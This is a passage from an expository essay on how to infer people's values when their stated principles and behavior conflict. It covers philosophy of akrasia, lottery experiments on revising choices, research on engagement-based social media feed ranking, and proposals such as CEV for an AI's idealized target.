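Designers can test a rule for choosing between principles and feelings on matched cases. Suppose one man believes in racial equality but recoils from a new neighbor of another race, while a second man believes in racial hierarchy but warms to such a neighbor. A designer who sides with the first man's principle and the second man's feeling is favoring equality, not following a rule about principles and feelings. She may be right to do so, but it would be misleading to tell the second man that the system had discovered who he really was. She should instead present her choice as a moral limit on what the system will serve, so that people who disagree can argue with it.

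She could also recruit reviewers who disagree about the moral question and see where their judgments of Daniel agree. If the vegetarian and the butcher both look at his Monday orders and his regrets and conclude that the bacon is a lapse, their agreement is stronger evidence than either opinion alone. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because they might share a bias about something else, such as how much loyalty a man owes his workmates.

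### Refusing to pick a general winner

Although Bennett is glad Huck's sympathy prevailed, he doesn't think sympathy should always win. A mother should hand her sick, screaming child to the doctor, however much she pities the child. Bennett says he gives his own sympathies no "blank cheque". But he also describes Heinrich Himmler, who organized the murder of millions of Jews and praised his men for overcoming their pity. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Bennett takes as signs of the conflict between his principles and his sympathies. Himmler should have let his sympathies change his principles.

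Huck decides to give up on morality and do whatever "come handiest at the time". Bennett thinks this goes too far, because principles can protect people from acting badly when they are angry, depressed or not feeling sympathetic. Each source can therefore correct the other, and neither should always prevail.

In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) argue that a person's act counts for more when it comes from deep beliefs and desires that conflict little with her other deep ones. Suppose Daniel has turned down better jobs to stay with his crew, and his interest in vegetarianism dates from a documentary he saw last month. The roll would then express more of him than his principle does. If he has raised money for animal shelters since he was twelve and joined the crew in March, the principle would express more. Arpaly and Schroeder meant to explain praise and blame,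 so using their idea to infer values extends it. It would also require knowing much more about Daniel's life than a record of his lunches shows.

*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* advises philosophers to drop the search for a real self if they explain moral responsibility by the quality of a person's will. Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, argues that a person can rationally hold two best judgments at once, one more comprehensive than the other. On Friday, Daniel might judge as a member of the crew that he should eat the roll, and also judge, considering his whole life, that he should give up meat. Sebo would call eating it akratic but would allow that it could be rational. A system that allowed only one ranking of beans and bacon would have to leave out one of those judgments.

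Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, disagrees with Arpaly and Jones that akrasia can itself be rational, but agrees that it can lead someone to a better judgment. The argument depends on how we state the requirement to act as we think best. Let J mean that Emily judges she ought to stay in the program, I that she intends to stay, and R that rationality requires something. There are two versions:

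Narrow: J → R(I)

Wide: R(J → I)

On the narrow version, if Emily judges that she ought to stay, rationality requires her to intend to stay. The wide version requires only that she not combine the judgment with a failure to form the intention, so she can satisfy it by committing herself to the program or by giving up the judgment. Hinchman defends a form of the wide version, on which rationality does not settle in advance whether she should change her judgment or her intention.

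Giving up the judgment because she forgot it or lost her nerve wouldn't count as reasoning, though. Hinchman describes someone who decides to invite a new romantic interest away for the weekend, reaches for the phone and pulls back. He may just be afraid, in which case he should probably make the call. But he may feel that he isn't a good judge of this matter right now, which can lead him to think again before he has found any particular flaw in his original reasons.

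A week before Emily quit, a friend could have helped her in this way by pointing out that her mood conflicted with her plan and asking whether she still trusted the plan. He wouldn't have needed to know the answer. Emily might have decided that one bad month was no reason to leave, or realized that she hadn't looked forward to a day in the lab since the spring.

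## What do people do when shown that their choices and principles conflict?

Some economists and psychologists have done in the laboratory roughly what Emily's friend could have done. They show people that a choice conflicts with a principle, then let them change the choice, give up the principle or leave both as they are. Most of these experiments use lotteries, because the principles for choosing between lotteries are exact enough for a researcher to be sure that someone has broken one.

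### Arguing people out of a choice

The most famous conflict of this kind comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a typical version, a person will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets, and has to make two separate choices:

| Ticket | Choice 1, safe | Choice 1, risky | Choice 2, safe | Choice 2, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2–11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
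| 12–100 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people play safe in the first choice because it makes them a millionaire for certain. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, so they try for the $5 million. This combination of choices breaks the sure-thing principle, which is that people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they pick. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options in each choice. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical, so someone who plays safe in one should play safe in the other.

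The statistician Leonard Savage had built the principle into his own theory, but he broke it when Allais put such a problem to him in 1952. Savage then changed his answers and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) note in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he still felt drawn to his first answers. Allais thought a prudent person could reasonably keep the first answers, because certainty has value in itself.

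Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind. Those who had broken the principle then read an argument for it, and those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's side. When everyone chose again, few changed their minds, and 17 of the 29 chose Allais's pattern. In a second experiment, 39 other people read and rated both arguments before choosing. They rated Allais's argument higher, but most of them followed Savage's principle when they chose. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results and drew no firm conclusion.

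Researchers in Osnabrück later repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real prizes. The share who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after they read an argument, because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Savage's argument persuaded 32 people to start following the principle, while 33 stopped following it after reading Allais's. At first, violations were split about equally between Allais's direction and the opposite one, which nobody defends. By the end, 50 of the 61 violations were in Allais's direction. The arguments seem to have cleared up some careless answers, but they did not make people more likely overall to follow the principle.

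### Letting people pick the principle

Slovic and Tversky's participants had never said that they accepted the sure-thing principle. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) began by asking people which principles they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six standard rules of rational choice. One was that someone who picks A over B, and B over C, should pick A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them, with real money at stake, or to make that choice themselves. They accepted the rules about 85% of the time. They also considered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would pick C over A, and accepted these about 10% of the time.

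Next came 33 lottery decisions, chosen because people in earlier studies had broken the rules on them. Participants who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. They then saw each conflict on a screen, with the rule beside their own choices, and could change either, both or neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck later had 500 people online do a shorter version with one rule, independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. The percentages here are shares of conflicts, not of people:

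| Conflicts with | Left both | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules (468) | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Their opposites (124) | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online (471) | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online (216) | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people who saw that their choices conflicted with a standard rule were more than three times as likely to change their choices to fit the rule as to drop it. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that breaking these rules is often a mistake by people's own standards. They assume the later decision is the better guide because people make it with more information.

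The online results are less reassuring, because people changed their choices to fit a perverse rule as often as to fit the sensible one. Only a quarter of online participants had accepted the perverse rule, and they tended to understand the task less well. But those who changed their choices to fit it had endorsed a principle, broken it and then obeyed it, which is the behavior that is supposed to reveal a mistake.

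### Reconsidering retirement plans

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students effectively the same choice about hypothetical retirement investments in several forms. For example, one question described an investment as two chance events in a row, and another gave only the overall chance of each result. If a student's answers differed, the computer displayed both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could make the answers match, keep both or switch both.

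Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later to repeat the process. They made their answers match in 46% of the conflicts they saw and left them different in the other 54%. A student who said that different answers made sense was in effect rejecting a principle, although none had been written down. When students kept a mismatch, they usually said that the two situations really were different (57%) or that the options were equally good (25%).

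Students could reconsider their answers more than once in each session. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, mismatches fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. Benjamin and colleagues infer that most of the original mismatches were mistakes, and that the revised choices are closer to what the students would want if they had thought everything through without error. If they are right, the procedure is a practical way to get a little closer to those ideal preferences.

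### Correction, consistency or deference

People might revise a choice because they have spotted an error, want to look consistent, or think the experimenter wants them to revise it.

In one of the earliest of these experiments, in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed principles of rational choice with business executives for about half an hour each, and most of their choices ended up consistent with the principles. Later researchers suspected that the interviewer had steered them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules give a rough idea of how large the effects of such deference can be. When people in the laboratory had accepted a perverse rule and broken it, they changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time. The same influences could also account for some of the 47% rate for the standard rules.

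Benjamin and colleagues used a different check. About half of the pairs of answers they asked students to reconsider already matched, and students changed these only 1.9% of the time. So the students weren't changing answers just because they were asked to reconsider. The check is weaker at ruling out a wish to look consistent, since students whose answers already match have no inconsistency to fix.

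A student who only wanted to be consistent could change either choice in a mismatched pair, and might change the other one a few weeks later. Benjamin and colleagues therefore compared each student's choices across the two sessions. First answers agreed across sessions 68.1% of the time, and final answers agreed 72.2% of the time. The students seem to have been moving towards lasting preferences, but a gain of four percentage points is modest compared with the large fall in mismatches, so much of the new consistency within a session did not carry over to the next.

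When students explained why they had revised, 46% said they had made a mistake at first, and 38% picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the principle. But the second answer sounds more like forming a new preference than correcting an error, which is what Charles Taylor would expect when people have to spell out what they want.

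Some revisions are probably just corrections. In an experiment by Breig and Feldman, which Benjamin and colleagues describe, people saw some of their earlier choices again, with no mention of any principle. Their choices still moved closer to the standard theory, from 0.676 to 0.761 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and changed them all to follow the rule. Someone who was nearly indifferent between the options loses little by following a rule.

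### Why someone might leave a conflict standing

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, people kept both the rule and the choices that broke it in more than a third of conflicts. Those choices might protect something the rule leaves out, in which case keeping both is less irrational than it looks. Savage's lingering attraction to his first answers could have reflected such a value, if part of him cared about never having to say he had thrown away a guaranteed fortune.

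Many of these conflicts have more ordinary explanations. People left 31% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, a difference that could be chance. In a version where it cost $1 to refuse a rule, which led people to accept more rules and so face more conflicts, the figure rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last, probably because people were getting tired. Confusion matters too. The most popular rule was to choose the lottery that gives a better chance of beating any given prize. It is hard to think of a value that would oppose this, yet people left 49% of their conflicts with the rule unresolved.

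One of Benjamin and colleagues' results is harder to attribute to tiredness or confusion. Students sometimes made a different investment choice after turning down a safe option than when they reached the same point without being offered one. According to the standard theory, the option they gave up should not affect their choice. This mismatch occurred in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end, while every other kind became much rarer. Benjamin and colleagues think it may reflect a real preference for some students. They tested whether people take more risks after giving up a sure thing, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

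People also knowingly choose options they expect to make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) asked people which of two hypothetical options they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. One pair, for example, was a job that pays less and a job that pays more but leaves less time for sleep. The answers usually agreed, but the differences were systematic. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status helped explain people's choices, beyond the well-being they expected for themselves. Nobody confronted the participants with these differences, but a woman told that her choice wouldn't maximize her happiness could sensibly have replied that she also cared about her family's happiness.

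In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people could keep a rule or drop it but not amend it, so anyone who wanted to add an exception would have had trouble saying so. Suppose Ruth agrees that she should divide her Saturdays fairly among her friends. Someone shows her a calendar full of trips to Colin, and she keeps both the principle and the trips. If she really accepts "fairly, except when I'm worn out," but can't put the exception into words, leaving the conflict alone is the most accurate answer she can give.

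An experimenter could test this by guessing the missing value, then changing the situation so that the value no longer matters but the principle still applies. Ruth could plan her Saturdays for a run of quiet weeks, or for weeks when Meg has promised an afternoon with no questions. If she then divides her time evenly, but goes back to Colin after draining weeks, the guess gains support. If she was only tired of the exercise, or hadn't understood it, the change should make no difference. The same test works for lotteries. Someone who wants to avoid regret should care less about a guaranteed million if she will never learn which ticket she drew. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* describes a related design, which adapts Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure to separate mistakes from real preferences such as avoiding regret. It varies how clearly people can see which of the lotteries'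 outcomes occur together.

The experimenter should also make leaving the conflict alone take as much effort as changing something. Leaving it alone took no effort in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, though their online version made people decide actively. The experimenter should show Ruth the conflict early in one session and late in another, then show her the amended principle alongside a plausible but false one. She should choose which to use for planning some Saturdays she hasn't thought about yet. If she picks the true one both then and weeks later, she has probably found her exception.

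### Moral choices

Nearly all of this evidence concerns money and risk, and even on those topics there is little of it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that try to distinguish mistakes from deliberate violations of a principle. People may give up a lottery choice more easily than a moral one, since few are attached to a particular gamble, such as a 25% chance of $12.

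In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) studied people who mostly endorsed the principle of doing whatever brings about the most good. After seeing a dilemma in which the great majority of people think it would be wrong to follow that principle, participants endorsed it less strongly, and the change lasted for several hours. With lotteries, people usually kept the principle and changed their choices, but Horne and colleagues picked a case where intuitions are unusually strong.

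Moral choices also shift when nobody has pointed out a conflict. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers roughly 10% to 18% of the time. They did so more often on cases they found difficult or took longer to decide.

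Someone who breaks her own principle in a single answer might therefore have reversed that answer the next day anyway. Similar noise affects choices about money. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* reports that 80% to 90% of experiments comparing people's choices with the values they put on lotteries were consistent with stable preferences, though more detailed data on individuals often revealed real differences. Before telling a hospital volunteer that her kidney decisions contradict her principles, a researcher should ask her the same questions on several days. If she keeps breaking the principle on the same cases, the conflict is worth showing to her.

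The food charity study came closest to a moral version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. When their choices conflicted with their written rules, some participants kept the rules and others sided with their choices. But fifteen people at one charity can't show which response is more common, and the study didn't include perverse rules for participants to reject or a second session weeks later. Experiments that use those controls to test people's own moral principles are hard to find.

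## What happens when recommendation systems follow behavior instead of stated values?

In the lottery experiments, people saw their choices beside their principles and could revise either, but social media users rarely get that chance. A program picks and orders the posts in their feeds, mainly by predicting what each person will do when they see them. These feed-ranking programs are the largest systems that infer what people want from how they behave.

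### How a feed turns behavior into a ranking

Platforms use the word "engagement" for actions such as clicking, liking, replying and watching. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, explain that the core of a ranking program is typically a weighted sum of predictions:

Score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(share) + …

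Each P is the estimated probability that this user will take a given action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Real systems often add hundreds of other terms, but changing the weights alone can change which item ranks first. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*.

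Suppose the program is choosing between two posts for a woman called Joan:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's garden | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| A joke about evicted tenants | 2% | 5% | 0.07 | 1.37 |

Joan sees the garden first when the weights are equal, but she sees the joke first when replies have more weight, even though disgust is the only reason she might reply to it.

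Ranking by engagement gets people to use a platform more. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed, and over the next three months their time on the platforms fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. This difference may not show that people like the ranked feed better, as revealed preference would suggest. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

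### How more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform could make its users worse off even if it wanted only to make them happy, rather than to earn money from their attention. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away.

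In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user. After each post, there is a probability p that the impulsive self carries on to the next without giving the reflective self a say. There is also a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. While it does, a post is worth v on average. After that, posts are worth nothing to it. Time spent on any post could have been worth W elsewhere. For someone who opens the app, this gives:

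Average number of posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts the reflective self wanted to see, and the second covers the posts that came after it had had enough. If v is 2 and W is 1:

| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Lasting interest (q) | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
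| 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

Across the first three rows, the posts become harder to resist, so the user views more of them and benefits less. In the fourth row, a visit would last 14 posts and leave her worse off by 4. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app, so she stays away. A platform that measured only visit length would see it increase until she suddenly quit.

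The last row has the same number of posts as the third but four times the benefit, because the posts hold her reflective interest for longer. The platform could not determine from the length of her visits which row she was in.

Whether the user comes back is better evidence, because in the model the reflective self makes that decision. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which short-term and long-term behavior moved in opposite directions. Facebook removed some of the penalties on clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube pushed tabloid-style videos down its rankings and lost 0.5% of viewing time within three weeks. After three months, viewing time had recovered and was growing. But returning is also a crude signal, because the user would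 come back in both the third row and the last, since 2 and 8 are both better than nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues allow that posts that attract the impulsive self may also be worth more to the reflective self, in which case use and benefit can rise together up to a point. But they count only the reflective self's benefit, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. That assumption seems right for an impulse like eating potato chips, but it would be wrong for someone whose impulse was a response to something she cared about and had never put into words.

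### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people want what an engagement-based ranking picks for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking.

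Participants rated all the tweets in a random order. These are the differences between the engagement ranking and the newest tweets, in standard deviations (a common rule of thumb calls 0.2 small and 0.5 medium):

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
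| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The program strongly favored angry tweets, but people liked its overall selection very slightly more than the newest tweets. Only its political selections did worse, and only slightly. So the audit supports a narrower complaint than the common one that feeds show people things they don't want.

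Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person by choosing the ten tweets that person most wanted to see from the same set, usually about twenty, and breaking ties at random. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement ranking. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

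People may prefer to hear from their own side, or they may have had little choice. About half of the available tweets had been picked for engagement, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a lot and readers didn't see more from their own side. An earlier study of Facebook that they discuss found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may endorse a bias towards their own political party when they stop to think, in which case asking them would preserve it.

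People in the audit said whether they wanted to see tweets like the one in front of them. They didn't have to say why, so someone could say yes to a tweet whose appeal she couldn't explain. The method would miss a value only if she also misjudged what she wanted to see.

### Stated values and replies on X

In the fall of 2024, Epstein and colleagues studied 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter), chosen to match the population in ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a questionnaire about their own values, based on a standard psychological list of 19, such as tradition, caring and security. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their "For You" feeds, and a language model labeled the values each post expressed.

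The accounts people followed fitted their values fairly well. The average rank correlation was 0.30, where 1 means the same order of priorities, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. But for the values that the "For You" ranking amplified from those accounts' posts, the correlation was −0.15. Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people did with posts over the next 24 hours:

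| Compared with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified by "For You" | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values, but replies hardly did, and for Democrats the relation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but X's program could give them far more weight. Epstein and colleagues therefore suggest a loop in which people reply to posts that offend them, the program predicts more replies to similar posts, and people see more of them.

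The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and their evidence about replies is limited. It comes from 961 actions by 149 people, so if 6.8% of those actions were replies, the last row of the table is based on only about 65. Another possible cause is the popularity of posts. Across the platform, the posts that drew the most engagement fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a program that favored popular posts could produce a partisan gap even if nobody replied in anger. When the researchers repeated the study, they found the gap again, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04).

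Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* overstates the result by saying users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most engagement was likes and reposts, which went to posts that fitted users' values.

Better support for the loop came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest reason people saw "ragebait", or posts that provoke anger. He said that X had since given predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X made this change without asking users about their values, by no longer treating replies to friends and replies to strangers as the same evidence.

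### Do people enjoy a calmer feed?

In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 Bluesky users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the influence of extreme users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that after the election the engagement feed showed people 57.3% more political posts than the newest-first feed. People with the third feed saw less toxic content than people with the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

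This is evidence against the idea that people must enjoy whatever holds their attention. It doesn't show that a feed based on stated values would do better, because none of the feeds ranked posts by participants' values. It is also unclear what participants enjoyed about the third feed. Kellogg Insight describes it as showing less from the loudest accounts, regardless of content, whereas Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not apply to other platforms.

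Enjoyment is an imperfect measure of benefit. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they ideally would want to. They used the answers to train a model of each kind of preference, then recommended an article to each of 6,488 new people. For 2,504 of them, the two models would have picked different articles. People were more likely to choose the article that matched their actual preferences (52% versus 40%), and they enjoyed it more. But those who read the article that matched their ideals felt better off (an average of 3.91 versus 3.20 on a seven-point scale) and were willing to pay about 19% more for the service.

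Both models learned from what people said they wanted, so this compared two kinds of statement. The ideal model suggested personal finance tips more often, while the other suggested a paternity scandal more often. Someone who has just read about pensions may report feeling better off because she thinks such articles are good for people, as Nisbett and Wilson would explain it. Checking her savings a year later would be a stronger test.

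### Adding surveys and controls to the ranking

Platforms already mix some stated preferences into their rankings. They ask a random sample of users about a post, for example whether it was worth their time, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop did this. One reported that the correlation between its predictions and people's real answers was typically only about 0.2. Even so, when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

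Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a larger trial with short videos. Facebook asked viewers how well a video matched their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by its older rules. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. Facebook then gave a modest boost to videos with high predicted ratings and demoted those with low ones. In tests on more than 10 million people, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Stated and revealed preferences moved in the same direction here, so the trial provides little evidence of what the company would do if better ratings meant less viewing.

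Surveys can also end up serving engagement, depending on which questions are chosen. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked viewers how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. They favor this question because it predicts who will come back the next day better than other survey questions do. But a compulsive gambler could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return to the casino, even if she wishes she wouldn't. A platform that picks questions by how well they predict behavior will tend to drop the ones where people's answers and habits disagree, which are the most useful for finding out which habits people regret.

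Buttons such as "show less" let people object without waiting for a survey. Meta has observed that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see less. On Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when the company trained a model on light negative feedback, such as closing a post, and used it in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

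Leaving a setting alone reveals much less about what people value. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72% turned the option on, but when it was on from the start, 35% left it on. People's values can explain hardly any of that difference.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people say directly which values they wanted in a feed, using a slider for each of the 19 values. They ran two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. The order of posts in the resulting feeds barely correlated with the engagement ranking (average rank correlation 0.06). People recognized the feed that reflected their choices 72.6% of the time when they adjusted one value and 61.5% of the time when they adjusted several. The sliders give people names for values they might not have thought of, but don't let them express values missing from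 the list.

Written instructions could be more flexible. A user might ask for "local news, but nothing that makes me want to argue." Participants in the 2023 workshop thought language models might make this possible but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences. Ellis and Huang's participants, who had a financial reason to write good instructions, still left out things their choices revealed.

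Some wishes are also about the feed as a whole. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) cared about its balance and range of perspectives. People can't express that by pressing "show less" on a single post, for much the same reason that Flanigan and Si's questions about one parcel at a time didn't reveal a wish for equality.

### Does an angry reply reveal a value?

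Suppose Joan says she cares about other people's welfare, and she answers the joke about evicted tenants by writing that nobody chooses to lose a home. Epstein and colleagues labeled the values in the posts people answered, not in the replies, so their method would count her reply as a poor match for her stated values even though she was defending them. Some of the mismatch they found may come from people arguing with posts that attacked their stated values.

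Her reply might also reveal something that the questionnaire missed. She might rank family and security first and concern for strangers near the bottom, yet over six months ignore nearly all political posts but reply to every one that mocks people who have lost their homes. She may care about this injustice without realizing it. A platform that followed only her questionnaire would remove the subject from her feed, and she might never find out that she cares about it.

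An engagement ranking would detect the pattern and respond badly, by showing Joan more mockery. She can care about evicted tenants without wanting to read jokes about them. She might be glad of news about evictions, or the address of a group that helps. If a survey asked only whether she wanted more posts like the joke, she would say no, and the platform might make the opposite mistake of concluding that the subject didn't interest her.

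Or she may just enjoy a fight, dislike the man who posted the joke, or want her friends to see her being decent. An observer could check whether she also responds to serious reports about evictions, and whether she argues just as often with jokes about subjects that don't matter to her. Volunteering for an evening with a tenants' group would be stronger evidence than another reply. The observer could then describe the value to her and see whether she recognizes it, taking the usual care not to lead her into agreeing.

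None of these studies made those checks. Milli and colleagues asked people how tweets made them feel and whether they wanted more of them, but not whether the subject mattered to them. In the Bluesky experiment, hardly anyone engaged with the toxic or moralizing posts, so most people would have left no angry replies to interpret.

Platforms could ask a better question fairly easily. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. A platform could ask Joan one question about the joke and another about its subject, and based on her answers it might show her fewer jokes about tenants and more news about evictions.

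## How could mixed evidence enter an idealized target?

A feed that learned from Joan's answers and her angry replies would serve her as she is now. An idealized target is what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. Her replies can affect that target only if the procedure for working it out uses them, and only some proposed procedures do.

### What CEV would extrapolate

Yudkowsky's CEV would start from the whole mind. The 2004 text describes extrapolating people's emotions and the ideas they pick up from each other, as well as their moral arguments. When a reader asked how this would work, Yudkowsky described modeling each person's mind in as much detail as the task needed. The AI would estimate what would happen if that mind gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or grew up for another fifty years.

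Yudkowsky also objected to giving an AI a short list of moral principles, for a reason that applies to values people cannot articulate. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and people interpret a principle using feelings they share with the speaker. An AI given only the principle might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

So an AI that ran CEV as described would not need Ruth to explain why she visits Colin, because its model of her would include the relief she feels in his kitchen, even if she could not put it into words.

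Some values could still be lost. The AI would ask which of a person's desires he wants it to take into account, and Huck might exclude his reluctance to betray Jim. CEV also acts only where people's wishes agree, and Yudkowsky thought most fine details of individual minds might make no difference to the result. Ruth might not lose much by this, because Yudkowsky imagined CEV choosing a few background rules for everyone, which could leave her free to take the bus.

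The worry about inarticulate values applies more strongly to proposals that use a written answer instead of the whole mind. In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested defining an AI's goal as whatever a person would write down after thinking for a very long time in an ideal simulated environment. The simulated person would have ordinary feelings, but the AI would act only on what she wrote. The worry is greater still for a system that reads someone's interview and predicts what she would conclude after months of debate, since it would start with only her words.

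### Testing a desire with facts

Philosophers had already described ways of idealizing a person that use more than argument. In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt proposes testing desires by exposing them to facts. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt calls this cognitive psychotherapy, and he counts a desire as irrational if it would fade under the treatment and rational otherwise. He rules out praise, blame, rewards, the influence of admired people and artificially induced relaxation, because any of these could bring in somebody else's values.

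A person doesn't have to defend a desire for it to pass this test. Ruth would picture the forty minutes on the bus and the invitations from Meg that she turned down. If she still wanted to see Colin, her desire would pass, even if the only reason she could give was "it's just easy."

Compulsions can also pass Brandt's test. Brandt accepted that some desires people learn very early would resist any amount of information and would therefore count as rational. Sennett objects that these would include the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers, and of an alcoholic who has lost his family and his job. Sennett suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that facts don't affect. A desire's survival is therefore fairly weak evidence of what Ruth values, because a compulsion may survive just as well as something she cares about.

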